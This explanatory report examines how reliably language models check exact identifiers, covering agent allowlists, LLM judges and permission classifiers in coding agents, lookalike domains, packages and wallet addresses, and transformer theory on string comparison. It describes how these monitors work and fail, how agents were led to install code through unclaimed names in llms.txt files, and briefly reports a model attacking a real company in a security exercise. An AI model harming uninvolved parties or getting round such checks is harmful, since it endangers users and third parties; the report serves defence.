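# How reliably language models perform exact identity checks in security decisions

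## What is an exact identity check, and when does a language model end up making one?

An exact identity check tests whether a presented identifier is the same as an approved one, and fails if even one character differs. An identifier is a string that stands for a party or a thing, such as a domain name, a software package name, a cryptocurrency wallet address or a user ID. Security software has long made these checks in ordinary code. Language models now make some of these checks too, because people use models to open links, install packages, pay invoices and approve what other programs do.

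A company runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, and instructs it to use only example.com. An email arrives with a link to exampel.com, which has two letters swapped. The agent should refuse the link, because owning example.com gives no control over exampel.com, which a stranger can register. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, uses the same swap to illustrate typosquatting, which is registering a misspelling of a known name to exploit the confusion.

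In ordinary code this takes a few lines. The program compares the link's domain with each entry in an allowlist, a list of the only identifiers it accepts. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the standard that defines the form of web addresses, describes comparing two strings character by character until two characters differ or one string runs out before the other. Here the comparison ends at the sixth character, where one name has an "l" and the other an "e", so the answer is no every time. A language model has no such procedure built in. It reads text as tokens, chunks that are often several characters long, and generates its answer as text. It may well answer correctly, but nothing in its construction guarantees that.

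### Two errors with different prices

A false accept occurs when the model approves an identifier other than the approved one, as when the agent opens exampel.com. A false reject occurs when the model refuses the approved identifier, for instance because somebody typed it in capitals.

*Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (Thaler, 2013), an Internet Architecture Board document, explains the effects of false matches and missed matches. When a match grants access, a false match gives someone powers they should not have, and a missed match locks out someone entitled to access. On a blocklist, these effects are reversed. For example, if a program blocks anything that matches exampel.com but treats capital and lowercase letters as different, an attacker can get through with a link to EXAMPEL.COM. The same error on an allowlist would only turn away a legitimate visitor.

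Making the comparison looser or stricter usually reduces one error and increases the other. Which error is worse depends on the setting, but Thaler observes that people almost always regard granting an unearned privilege as far worse than denying service. The comparison rules for web addresses follow that preference by keeping missed matches low while "strictly avoiding false positives". The preference makes sense for agents too. A false reject typically stalls a task or leads to a question for the user, so somebody notices and corrects the list, but a false accept can send a password or a payment to a stranger without producing an error message.

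An attacker can also choose the input, trying a few hundred misspellings and keeping the one that works. A model that is right about 99% of the names in a test set may therefore still be wrong about the name the attacker uses.

### Five things "is this the right one?" can mean

The agent's instruction looks precise, but a person asking whether a link is the right one could have any of five questions in mind.

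1. Is it the same string? `example.com` and `exampel.com` are different strings.
2. Is it the same after conversion to canonical form, the single agreed spelling to which equivalent versions are converted before comparison? `HTTP://www.EXAMPLE.com/` and `http://www.example.com/` differ as strings and become identical.
3. Is it the same registrable domain, the part of a web address that someone registers and controls? `help.example.com` and `example.com` have the same one.
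4. Does the same party control it? The company behind `example.com` might also own `example-shop.test`, and neither string reveals this.
5. Is it a party suitable for this task? `example.com` can be the genuine site of a genuine supplier and still be the wrong place to upload the payroll.

The kind of identifier determines how much a string comparison can settle. Thaler calls an identifier absolute if two copies match only when every byte agrees, as with IP addresses in binary form. Definite identifiers allow some variation but have one well-specified method of comparison. For example, the standard for web addresses specifies how to ignore capitalization in the "http" at the front. Human names are indefinite because they have no single method of comparison, and a Turkish reader and an English reader may reasonably disagree about whether two spellings match.

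A program needs to convert web addresses to a standard form before comparing them, because many spellings lead to the same place. Berners-Lee lists `http://example.com`, `http://example.com/`, `http://example.com:/` and `http://example.com:80/` as equivalent, since http uses port 80 by default and an empty path means the same as a single slash. *Guidelines for URL Display*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives a more complicated example, in which `https://ExAmPle.com:443/one/%2e./Tw%2fo/` becomes `https://example.com/Tw%2fo/`. The conversion puts the host into lower case, drops the default port and decodes `%2e` into a dot. This produces `..`, the instruction to go up one level, which removes `/one/`. After steps like these, the program can test for plain equality, provided that everyone involved converts addresses in the same way.

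Comparing two names exactly does not settle who is behind them. Textuality's *How to Compare Uniform Resource Identifiers* explains that a comparison can often establish that two addresses are equivalent, but can never establish that they identify different things, because one resource may have any number of addresses. Different strings may therefore belong to the same party. Matching strings are also unreliable evidence that the party is the same. A domain's owner may carry a third party's content under its own name, which Chromium acknowledges is a source of confusion about where a page comes from. Ordinary names, unlike domains, can belong to several parties at once. In a security exercise that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

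Someone who writes "use only example.com" probably cares about who controls the domain and uses the name as a stand-in for that party. This works well because only one registrant holds a given domain at a time. But the instruction doesn't specify whether to accept `help.example.com`, the company's second domain, or a file the company hosts on someone else's storage service. A strict string comparison rejects all three. A model interpreting the instruction can accept them, which is sometimes what the author wanted, but the same flexibility can lead it to accept a lookalike name, an identifier made or chosen to be mistaken for another.

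### Which part of a web address decides who controls the site

The registrable domain is easy to lose among the other parts of an address. Consider this link, built to mislead:

`https://example.com@help.exampel.com/example.com/login?from=example.com`

The approved name appears in it three times, and the link does not go there.

| Part | In this link | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the protocol for fetching the page |
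| User part | `example.com` | Optional login name, before the @ |
| Subdomain | `help` | Label that the domain's owner adds at will |
| Registrable domain | `exampel.com` | The name someone registered; decides who controls the site |
| Path | `/example.com/login` | Points to a page within the site |
| Query | `from=example.com` | Passes extra data to the site |

To find the registrable domain, a program takes the text between the double slash and the next slash, question mark or hash sign. It discards everything up to and including the @, and any port number after a colon. This leaves the host, `help.exampel.com`, which the program reads from the right. The host ends with the public suffix, under which independent parties can register names. The registrable domain is that suffix plus the label before it.

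The last two labels of an address are not always the registrable domain. In `bbc.co.uk`, the public suffix is `co.uk`, so the registrable domain has three labels, and software needs a maintained list of suffixes to identify it. Only dots separate labels, so `not-really-paypal.com`, an example from Chromium, is a separate registration from `paypal.com` even though it ends in the same letters.

According to Chromium, a website has complete control over the subdomain, user part, path and query, and can craft them to misrepresent which site the visitor is on. In 2005, Berners-Lee warned about deceptive user parts with the address `ftp://cnn.example.com&story=breaking_news@10.0.0.1/top_story.htm`, which a hurried reader takes for a news site but which leads to the numeric host after the @.

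The registrable domain shows who ultimately controls a page but not always who wrote it, because, as Chiba and colleagues point out, the registrant can delegate a subdomain to somebody else. Over plain http, someone on the network between the reader and the site can also alter the content, so even a correct domain is poor evidence of where the page came from.

### Where the model sits

A language model can end up comparing strings without anyone deciding that it should. This happens when someone writes the rule as a sentence and the model is the only part of the system that processes natural language. Current products put a model in that position in at least three ways.

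#### An agent acting on its own reading of a written rule

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a text file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. A team could add a line such as "download packages only from example.com". Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration". The model writes a download command from a text in which the rule is one passage among many, and no separate step compares the command with the rule. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other. To block an action whatever the model decides, a team has to use a hook, which is code that runs before the agent uses a tool.

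#### An LLM judge approving another program's action

An LLM judge is a language model asked to allow or deny an action that another program or model proposes. Claude Code's auto mode uses one. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies fixed rules that allow an action, deny it or require a prompt, and most of these rules decide the outcome immediately. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory without review. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, which blocks actions that go beyond the request or target unrecognised infrastructure.

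To recognise infrastructure, the classifier needs a list of what the organisation trusts. By default, the list contains only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for it. Administrators can add domains, storage buckets and repositories, and Anthropic tells them to describe these as they would to a new engineer: "Entries are prose, not regex or tool patterns." (A regex is a formal pattern that code matches against text.) The classifier treats anything not on the list as external. The list therefore serves as an allowlist, but a model interprets the English entries instead of code comparing characters.

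The classifier receives the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md text and the agent's proposed commands. Claude Code withholds the results of earlier tool calls so that hostile text in a web page cannot influence the classifier directly. If the agent had fetched the email with a tool, the classifier would receive a command containing exampel.com and a description of trusted domains, but not the email itself. The classifier also considers limits that the user states in conversation, such as "use only example.com". It rereads them from the transcript at each check, and Anthropic cautions that a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. The company recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

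This arrangement is now common. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps. The argument for it is that people do the same job badly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. These results are a strong argument for using a model instead of a tired human, but weaker evidence about lookalike names, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and a destination with two letters swapped is not.

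OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly lets a separate reviewer agent take over approvals from the user. The reviewer handles requests such as network connections that the current policy has blocked and, in the browser, access to a new website or domain, which closely resembles the example.com case. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript that typically includes relevant tool outputs, so it may see the email, which Claude Code's judge would not. OpenAI describes the feature as "not a deterministic security guarantee" and says it can make mistakes, especially in adversarial contexts.

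#### A model sorting security alerts

In alert triage, the model decides whether an existing alert deserves a person's attention, rather than whether an action can proceed. The Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft Defender runs whenever a supported alert appears. Its longest-established use is triaging emails that employees have reported as phishing, and Microsoft also offers it in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. Microsoft contrasts the agent's language-model analysis of reported emails with reliance on static rules.

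Such an alert often involves an exact identity question, namely whether the sender's domain, or the domain behind the link, is the company's own or a near copy. Chiba and colleagues tested a bare version of this decision. An application submits one domain name, and the model returns true to raise an alert or false to let the domain pass, with no web page, registration record or reputation data to consult. Some prompts supply the real brand's official domain for comparison, and others leave the model to recall it.

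Microsoft's agent has more information than a bare name, but it also acts on its verdict. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the alert as malicious, and resolves the alert as a false positive if it classifies it as a false alarm. A false accept therefore closes the report from the one employee who noticed the swapped letters. An analyst can read the agent's recorded reasons and change the classification, but has little reason to check an alert that is already resolved.

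## How often are lookalike names used in attacks?

Attackers register hundreds of thousands of lookalike domains and plant tens of millions of lookalike cryptocurrency addresses. These totals show how active attackers are, but most of the names probably never fool anyone, so measuring how well the trick works requires counting victims and losses.

### Domains

The swapped letters in `exampel.com` are a case of typosquatting, which relies on the reader missing a small difference. Combosquatting keeps the brand's spelling and adds a word, as in `example-login.com`. It relies on the reader assuming that the brand owns the longer name, which is a reasonable guess because companies do register names like that.

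The founding long-term studies are about a decade old. Agten and colleagues published a seven-month study of typosquatting in 2015, and Kintis and colleagues published a study of combosquatting in 2017. The 2017 study found that nearly 60% of abusive combosquatting domains lasted more than 1,000 days, according to a summary in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026).

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examines 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. At least five scanners had flagged each domain as malicious. The researchers estimate that attackers created 1.36 million of the domains and that the rest were legitimate sites they had taken over. Of the attacker-created domains, 114,034 (8.4%) contained the name of a known brand.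 This figure counts registrations and doesn't measure how many people each domain fooled.

The figure is also rough. Mashood and Nabeel searched the registered names for 7,154 brand names as exact strings. This works well for combosquatting but misses most misspellings, since "exampel" does not contain "example". It also misses brands that attackers put in a subdomain, because the dataset holds only registrable domains. Some matches are probably accidental. Logitech ranks second among the imitated brands, with 5,900 domains, but its search string was "logi", which also occurs in "login". The result for WhatsApp, which ranks first with 19,511 domains, is more convincing.

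Attackers use new names soon after registering them. Among attacker-created domains with a known registration date, 30% appeared on VirusTotal within a week of registration and half within 60 days. (This fits the 1,000-day lifespans in the older study, because a domain can stay online long after a scanner first flags it.) A list of known bad domains will therefore miss many lookalikes in their first days, while an allowlist blocks them from the start.

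Counts of all malicious domains are much larger. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* found more than 1.5 million domain names in phishing attacks over a year, and concluded that criminals had registered 77% of them for malicious purposes. Rose and Aaron (2026), also of Interisle, wrote in *Submission of Interisle research report* that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domains, such as those ending in .com, registered during 2025. But many malicious domains don't imitate anyone. Mashood and Nabeel found that 78% of attacker-created domains were registered in batches of five or more through one registrar on one day, often as short strings of letters and digits apparently generated by a script. A model is unlikely to mistake such a string for a brand, so these totals overstate how often an exact identity check is difficult.

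The number of trademark disputes is much smaller. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports that the World Intellectual Property Organization, the busiest venue for domain name complaints, handled a record 6,282 disputes in 2025, only 90 more than in 2023. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* adds that decisions across all five dispute providers fell very slightly that year. These figures cover only the names that brand owners chose to dispute, so they are poor evidence of how many lookalikes exist or whether that number is growing.

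### Packages and agent add-ons

Programmers install most third-party code by name from a public registry, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Typosquatters exploit this by publishing malicious code under names that differ by one or two letters from those of popular packages. Earlier researchers have catalogued thousands of such attacks.

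Some attacks on package names don't need a misspelling. In 2021, the researcher Alex Birsan disclosed dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a public package under the exact name of a company's internal one, and the company's software fetches the public package instead. The two names are identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the code comes from a different place.

Recent counts of lookalike packages are scarcer than counts of lookalike domains, partly because a similar spelling is weak evidence of an attack. The npm registry holds about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000. Churilov found that 81 of 104 nonexistent package names suggested by language models were within two edits of a registered package. A count based on spelling alone would therefore include many harmless packages whose names are similar to a popular one.

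Registries of add-ons for AI agents are newer and have had a more basic problem, with unrelated accounts holding packages under official names. ClawHub hosts plugins for Claude, OpenClaw and other agents, and it uses scopes, prefixes such as `@openclaw/`, to show who published a package. In June 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that 23 plugins under the official `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` scopes belonged to unrelated accounts. ClawHub had not reserved those scopes to their owners for every package already published, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. One plugin was named `@openclaw/fiat-wallet`, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. ClawHub removed the misleading plugins from public view within two days and set up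 a process for claiming a scope.

The figure of 23 counts published plugins and doesn't show that anyone installed them or that their code was malicious. But it does show a limit of exact checks. The prefix was spelled correctly, so a rule such as "install only from `@openclaw`" would have accepted every plugin under that scope, whether code or a model applied the rule.

### Wallet addresses

An Ethereum address consists of "0x" and 40 hexadecimal characters, which are the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Few people can remember one, and most wallet software displays only the first and last few characters. Address poisoning exploits both facts, together with the habit of copying an address from an earlier payment. It usually works like this:

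1. The attacker watches Ethereum's public ledger and sees the victim pay somebody.
2. The attacker generates random addresses until one has the same first and last characters as the payee's.
3. The attacker places this lookalike in the victim's transaction history, using a transfer of a tiny amount, a zero amount or a worthless token that imitates a real one.
4. The victim later copies the lookalike from the history, sees the expected characters at each end, and pays the attacker.

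Attackers can also keep a stock of addresses and wait for a payment involving an address that resembles one of them, as Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) describe in *There Will Be Spam*.

*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly one attack succeeded in May 2024. The victim first sent 0.05 ether to the intended address, possibly as a precautionary test. That payment gave the attacker an opening, and within minutes a lookalike address sent the victim zero ether and 0.05 of a fake token. About an hour later, the victim sent the lookalike 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, worth about $70 million. The two addresses shared their first four and last six characters, so a wallet that shows four at each end would display both as `0xd9A1…3a91`.

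Dau and colleagues found 56.4 million address poisoning attempts on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025. They counted a transfer as an attempt if the suspicious address shared at least three characters at each end with an address the target had dealt with before. The most common pattern, a match of four characters at each end, accounted for 17.4 million attempts.

| Characters matched at start and end | Attempts | Random addresses needed, on average, to match one target |
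|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 17.4 million | 4.3 billion |
| 3 and 6 | 15.9 million | 69 billion |
| 7 and 8 | over 1.4 million | 1.2 quintillion |

Each character has 16 possible values, so matching *n* of them takes about 16ⁿ tries, which gives the figures in the last column. An attacker willing to match any of a million recent payees needs roughly a million times fewer tries for each hit, which helps explain how an attacker could match fifteen characters. Checking a few more characters therefore gives a person or program only limited protection. Comparing all 40 would expose every one of these lookalikes, provided the approved address came from somewhere other than the poisoned history.

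In 80% of the attempts that used genuine tokens, and in nearly all that used fake ones, the planted entry in the victim's history shows a transfer from the victim to the attacker. This is possible because Ethereum's token standard lets a third party trigger a transfer of zero tokens without the owner's approval, and the creator of a fake token can make it record any transfer. Some attackers also copy the digits of the real payment, following a transfer of 16 ether with one of 0.000016. An assistant that verifies a payee by looking for past payments to the same address would find an apparent payment to the attacker.

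Successful attacks are rare, but a few take very large sums. Dau and colleagues identified 4,209 payments from victims, or about one for every 13,400 attempts, worth about $166.3 million in total. A single $70 million payment makes up more than 40% of that, while over half of the payments were worth less than $1,000. The total measures what victims sent, which can be more than they finally lost. In one 2023 case, the company Tether froze 20 million of its dollar-linked tokens after a victim had sent them.

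Pahari and colleagues looked for Ethereum transactions between September 2023 and July 2025 that changed nothing on the ledger except the fee, and attributed 53% of the successful ones to address poisoning. Their own counts point to a lower share. The 53% seems to come from dividing all 3.76 million poisoning transactions, including about a million that failed, by the 7.05 million of these transactions that succeeded, whatever their purpose. Counting only successful transactions in both numbers gives 39%. The trick hardly ever works, so attempting it this often makes sense only because each attempt is so cheap.

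### Names that models invent

Typosquatters alter a real name, but language models have given attackers another method. When someone asks a model for a package or a web page, it sometimes produces a plausible name that nobody has registered. An attacker can ask the same questions, register the names that come up, and wait. For packages, this is called slopsquatting. An invented name may have no original to compare it with, so a search for near misses can fail to catch it, though an allowlist still blocks it.

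Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the equivalent for domains in June 2026. It gave 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. Threat-intelligence systems already listed 13,229 of them (0.6%) as malicious, and another 37% led nowhere. Unit 42 did not measure how many people followed such addresses. It designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept false premises, so ordinary users would probably see lower rates.

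Unit 42's headline figure of about 250,000 invented domains that an attacker could still register conflicts with its own breakdown. Of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere, Unit 42 classes about 89% as invented pages or subdomains on domains that somebody already owns. That leaves about 87,630 addresses on unregistered domains, too few to include 250,000 different domains, so 87,630 is the safer upper limit.

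Unit 42 also watched for attackers registering the names its models had invented, and found several cases. On 8 March 2026, the models produced 13 addresses on a nonexistent domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered that domain 23 days later and put up a phishing site. Another attacker waited 51 days and then used another invented domain to spread a malicious Android app.

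This timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the attackers got their ideas from a model. Several of the names add a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand, which is ordinary combosquatting. Criminals had used one of them, which imitates a bank in the United Arab Emirates, for 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Models and criminals may simply produce the same plausible names independently. Either way, the names a model generates can help defenders predict which domains to watch. Unit 42 does not report any victim who reached one of these sites because a model suggested it.

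The evidence on packages is better. Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) tested 16 models on 576,000 coding tasks and found that 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Churilov ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked each name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than the others. The weaker models have therefore improved greatly, but the best rate is almost the same as the 3.59% GPT-4 Turbo achieved in the earlier study.

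All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach the customers of several companies by registering just one name. More than half of those names were also lookalikes, one edit away from the name of a registered package.

Attackers have so far made little use of the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25 (about 1%) within roughly six months, and one of those carried malware. The others are not necessarily hostile, because researchers and defenders also register such names. Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names public during that time, but people registered the names on it no more often than the rest, although the groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, at least 23 package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries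 later removed.

Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed at the time, which leaves out names that are real but wrong. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may recommend `tabula`, when the right package is `tabula-py`. In *Slopsquatting*, the software developer Schipper (2026) found that `tabula` is an unrelated text-formatting program on PyPI, last updated in 2012. He also cites an August 2026 paper by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, who found that half of the invented names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Checking whether a package exists in the registry does not protect against these lookalikes.

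Schipper's records suggest that the problem may be smaller in daily work. His coding agents proposed 34 different packages during August 2026, and the only one missing from the registries was a tool he had written but never published. The records cover only one developer's laptop, but his agents were doing real tasks, whereas Churilov's models answered isolated questions and could not look anything up.

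### Unclaimed names in documentation for agents

An agent can also get an unsafe name from instructions someone else wrote. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site and lists its important pages for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files.

In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup reported on such files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of these domains (about 2%), a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). The causes may include abandoned or renamed packages, copying errors and unchecked documentation written by a model.

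The researchers then registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the first response came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and that a few dozen more followed. The agents that ran the code included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

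These responses came from actual executions, so counting them comes closer to counting victims than anything else in the research on packages. But no agent had to confuse two names. The name in the install command exactly matched the one in the documentation, which was wrong, so comparing the two would have approved the package every time. To stop the installation, a company would have needed its own list of approved packages or a rule against treating a website's text as a command.

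### How many of these attacks passed through a model?

These figures don't show whether lookalike names fooled people or AI agents. VirusTotal's records show when a domain appeared and which scanners flagged it, but not whether a person or an agent opened the link. The Ethereum ledger shows that a victim's wallet paid a lookalike address, but not whether a person or an agent selected it. Much of the Ethereum data dates from 2023 and 2024, when few people let an agent make payments, so people likely made most of those 4,209 mistakes. Unit 42 and Churilov recorded what models wrote when researchers questioned them, and their results don't include installations or visits by the public.

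The experiment with llms.txt files is the exception, because agents did run the packages. But the published accounts don't include the number of agents that read the same files and installed nothing, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Calculating it would require logs from the companies that run agents, showing the name each agent received, the name its user had approved and what the agent did next.

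## Can a model that reads tokens tell two nearly identical strings apart?

A language model nearly always receives enough information to tell `exampel.com` from `example.com`. Models read tokens instead of letters, but tokenization rarely removes the difference between two names. It changes how the difference is represented, and the model still has to detect it and base its answer on it. In published tests, models that answer immediately often fail at this kind of task, while large reasoning models do much better.

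### How a misspelling changes the tokens

Many language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens, including all seven that Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested in *CharBench*, a benchmark of questions about the letters in words. The method starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds a rule that merges this pair into one piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. To tokenize new text, software applies the merges in the order it learned them. Common words usually end up as one token and rare strings as several.

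Consider a tokenizer with only four merges. The list is illustrative and does not come from a real model.

1. `p` + `a` → `pa`
2. `pa` + `y` → `pay`
3. `pa` + `l` → `pal`
4. `pay` + `pal` → `paypal`

The table applies it to a genuine name and to a lookalike that ends in the digit 1.

| Step | `paypal` | `paypa1` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p · a · y · p · a · l | p · a · y · p · a · 1 |
| Merge 1 | pa · y · pa · l | pa · y · pa · 1 |
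| Merge 2 | pay · pa · l | pay · pa · 1 |
| Merge 3 | pay · pal | pay · pa · 1 |
| Merge 4 | paypal | pay · pa · 1 |

The two names share five of their six characters but none of their final tokens. In this example, the misspelling stands out more in tokens than on a screen.

A tokenizer is lossless if joining the tokens together always restores the original text. A lossless tokenizer can't produce the same tokens for two different strings, because one token sequence can't restore both. Any difference between an approved name and a lookalike therefore appears in the tokens the model receives.

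Some tokenizers lose information because they first clean the text, commonly with Unicode normalization, which replaces certain characters with standard equivalents. Under the form called NFKC, the full-width letter `ａ`, used in East Asian typesetting, becomes an ordinary `a`. A name with the full-width letter then produces the same tokens as the plain name, so the model cannot tell them apart. NFKC does not change the Cyrillic `а` into the Latin `a`, so that difference survives normalization. Tokenizers that convert text to lower case, or replace every unfamiliar character with a single "unknown" token, also lose information. Converting to lower case is harmless in a domain name, but it can make two different paths in a web address identical.

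Conversely, one string can produce different tokens in different surroundings. Suppose the toy tokenizer had an earlier merge that joined `/` and `p`. The name `paypal` on its own would still be one token, but `/paypal` would become `/p · a · y · pal`. An allowlist entry and the same name inside a link could then have no token in common. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of practical character-level tasks, shows real tokenizers merging the symbols on a text map with their neighbours and the dividers in a table with the contents of its cells.

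Two strings can be made of different tokens and still spell the same name. To accept `/p · a · y · pal` and reject `pay · pa · 1`, a model must have learned how its tokens are spelled. It receives each token as an entry number in a vocabulary, which doesn't contain the letters, so it has to learn the spelling from patterns in its training text. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 synthetic character tasks and found that models became able to do them suddenly and only late in training.

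Hou and colleagues also looked for spelling information inside one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained a simple classifier to predict how many times each character occurred in the input from the model's internal activations. The activations held much more of this information after the first two or three layers. They held the most for ordinary words, less for misspelled words, and the least for random letters. This is unhelpful for security, because typosquatters use misspellings and wallet addresses look random. The classifier also was not trained to predict character order. Since `example` and `exampel` contain the same letters, a model could hold perfect counts for both and still fail to distinguish them.

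### What a comparison requires

Comparing two strings involves pairing each character in one with its counterpart in the other. A single mismatch then has to outweigh all the matches.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose layers use attention to pass information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention head scores the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.

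Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a two-layer transformer can compare strings exactly. Their construction places one string after the other. In the first layer, each position in the second string attends to its counterpart in the first, copies the symbol there and checks whether the two match. The second layer averages the results, which shows whether there was any mismatch. The network's width and numerical precision need to grow only with the logarithm of the string length.

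A single layer needs far more width. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed this by imagining that Alice holds one string and Bob the other. They could compute the output of a one-layer transformer by exchanging 3*m*(*p* + log *N*)*H* bits, where *m* is the width, *p* the numerical precision in bits, *H* the number of attention heads and *N* the input length. But to always decide correctly whether their strings are equal, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to *N*. The layer's size therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the input length. This limit hardly matters for commercial models because they have dozens of layers.

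Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist, so Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. In one experiment, the unequal pairs differed in exactly one position. The transformers were almost always right on inputs of up to 400 symbols, or about 200 per string. However, a network could solve this version by comparing symbol counts, because replacing one symbol changes them. Such a network would still accept `exampel` as a match for `example`, because both contain the same letters. To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers ran another experiment in which the network had to reproduce the first string symbol by symbol. Transformers were again nearly perfect.

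These results show that the architecture can learn exact comparison, but the conditions were favourable. The networks were trained only on this task, and every input was two aligned strings with a separator between them. In an agent's input, the approved domain may be thousands of tokens away from the link, and the tokenizer may have split the two differently.

### Can one character get lost in a long input?

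Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that it can, under certain assumptions. If a transformer uses ordinary "soft" attention, changing one symbol in an input of length *n* changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by *n*. (The result excludes the last symbol.)

Suppose all of one attention head's scores lie between −*A* and *A*. The softmax function, which converts scores into weights, gives a position with score *s* a weight proportional to e^*s*. No position can then have a weight greater than e^(2*A*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of positions. As the input gets longer, this limit falls for every position, including the one with the wrong character.

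The input length at which this matters depends on the size of the scores. With scores between −1 and 1, one position in a 1,000-token input can have at most 0.74% of the weight. With scores between −5 and 5, e^(2*A*) is about 22,000, so the formula places no limit on the weight in any input shorter than about 22,000 tokens. The length *n* counts every token in the input, including those in a long prompt around a short name.

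Hahn's proof assumes that the weights stay fixed as inputs get longer and that the network's operations are smooth. It leaves out layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations and can magnify a small difference. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that the bound is too pessimistic, since it suggests that transformers should struggle with questions that depend only on the first symbol of a string, which they learn well. Adding layer normalization or making attention scores larger for longer inputs removes the limit.

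Equality is also easier to compute than many other functions because a single mismatch proves that two strings differ. Hahn describes how a transformer can recognise strings containing only ones if an attention head focuses on any zero. Once an earlier layer has marked the mismatches between two strings, an attention head can look for a mark in the same way.

Hahn and Rofin proposed average sensitivity as a better guide to what transformers learn badly. It is the number of positions in an input where changing one symbol would change the answer, averaged over all inputs of that length. Changing any bit in a string changes its parity, which is whether it contains an even number of ones, so parity's average sensitivity equals the string's length. They proved that when a transformer computes a function this sensitive on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights spoil its answers. This helps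 explain why training has trouble finding those weights.

Equality has very low average sensitivity. Two random strings usually differ in many places, so changing one bit leaves them different. For two strings of *m* bits each, the average sensitivity is 4*m*/2^*m*, or about 0.04 for ten-bit strings. Hahn and Rofin's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect equality to be hard to learn. But the pairs that matter for security are identical or nearly so. If the two strings are identical, changing any one of their 2*m* bits changes the answer, and a lookalike name is designed to differ very little from the real one. A model could learn a rough measure of similarity that gives the right answer for nearly every random pair but the wrong one for lookalikes.

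Writing out the reasoning makes the problem easier by dividing it into small steps. A model can spell out both names and compare one pair of letters at a time, keeping track only of whether it has found a mismatch. Hahn and Rofin proved that in such step-by-step processes, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the input is. When they trained a transformer to compute parity in steps, the brittleness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the analysis to other sensitive tasks, such as multiplication and finding a median.

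These theorems don't give an error rate for any commercial model. Hahn and Rofin's results describe what happens as inputs become very long, and they apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Chatbots are typically decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The theory still suggests that asking a model for an immediate yes or no about two nearly identical names is riskier than having it write out a comparison first.

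### Counting letters is a different task

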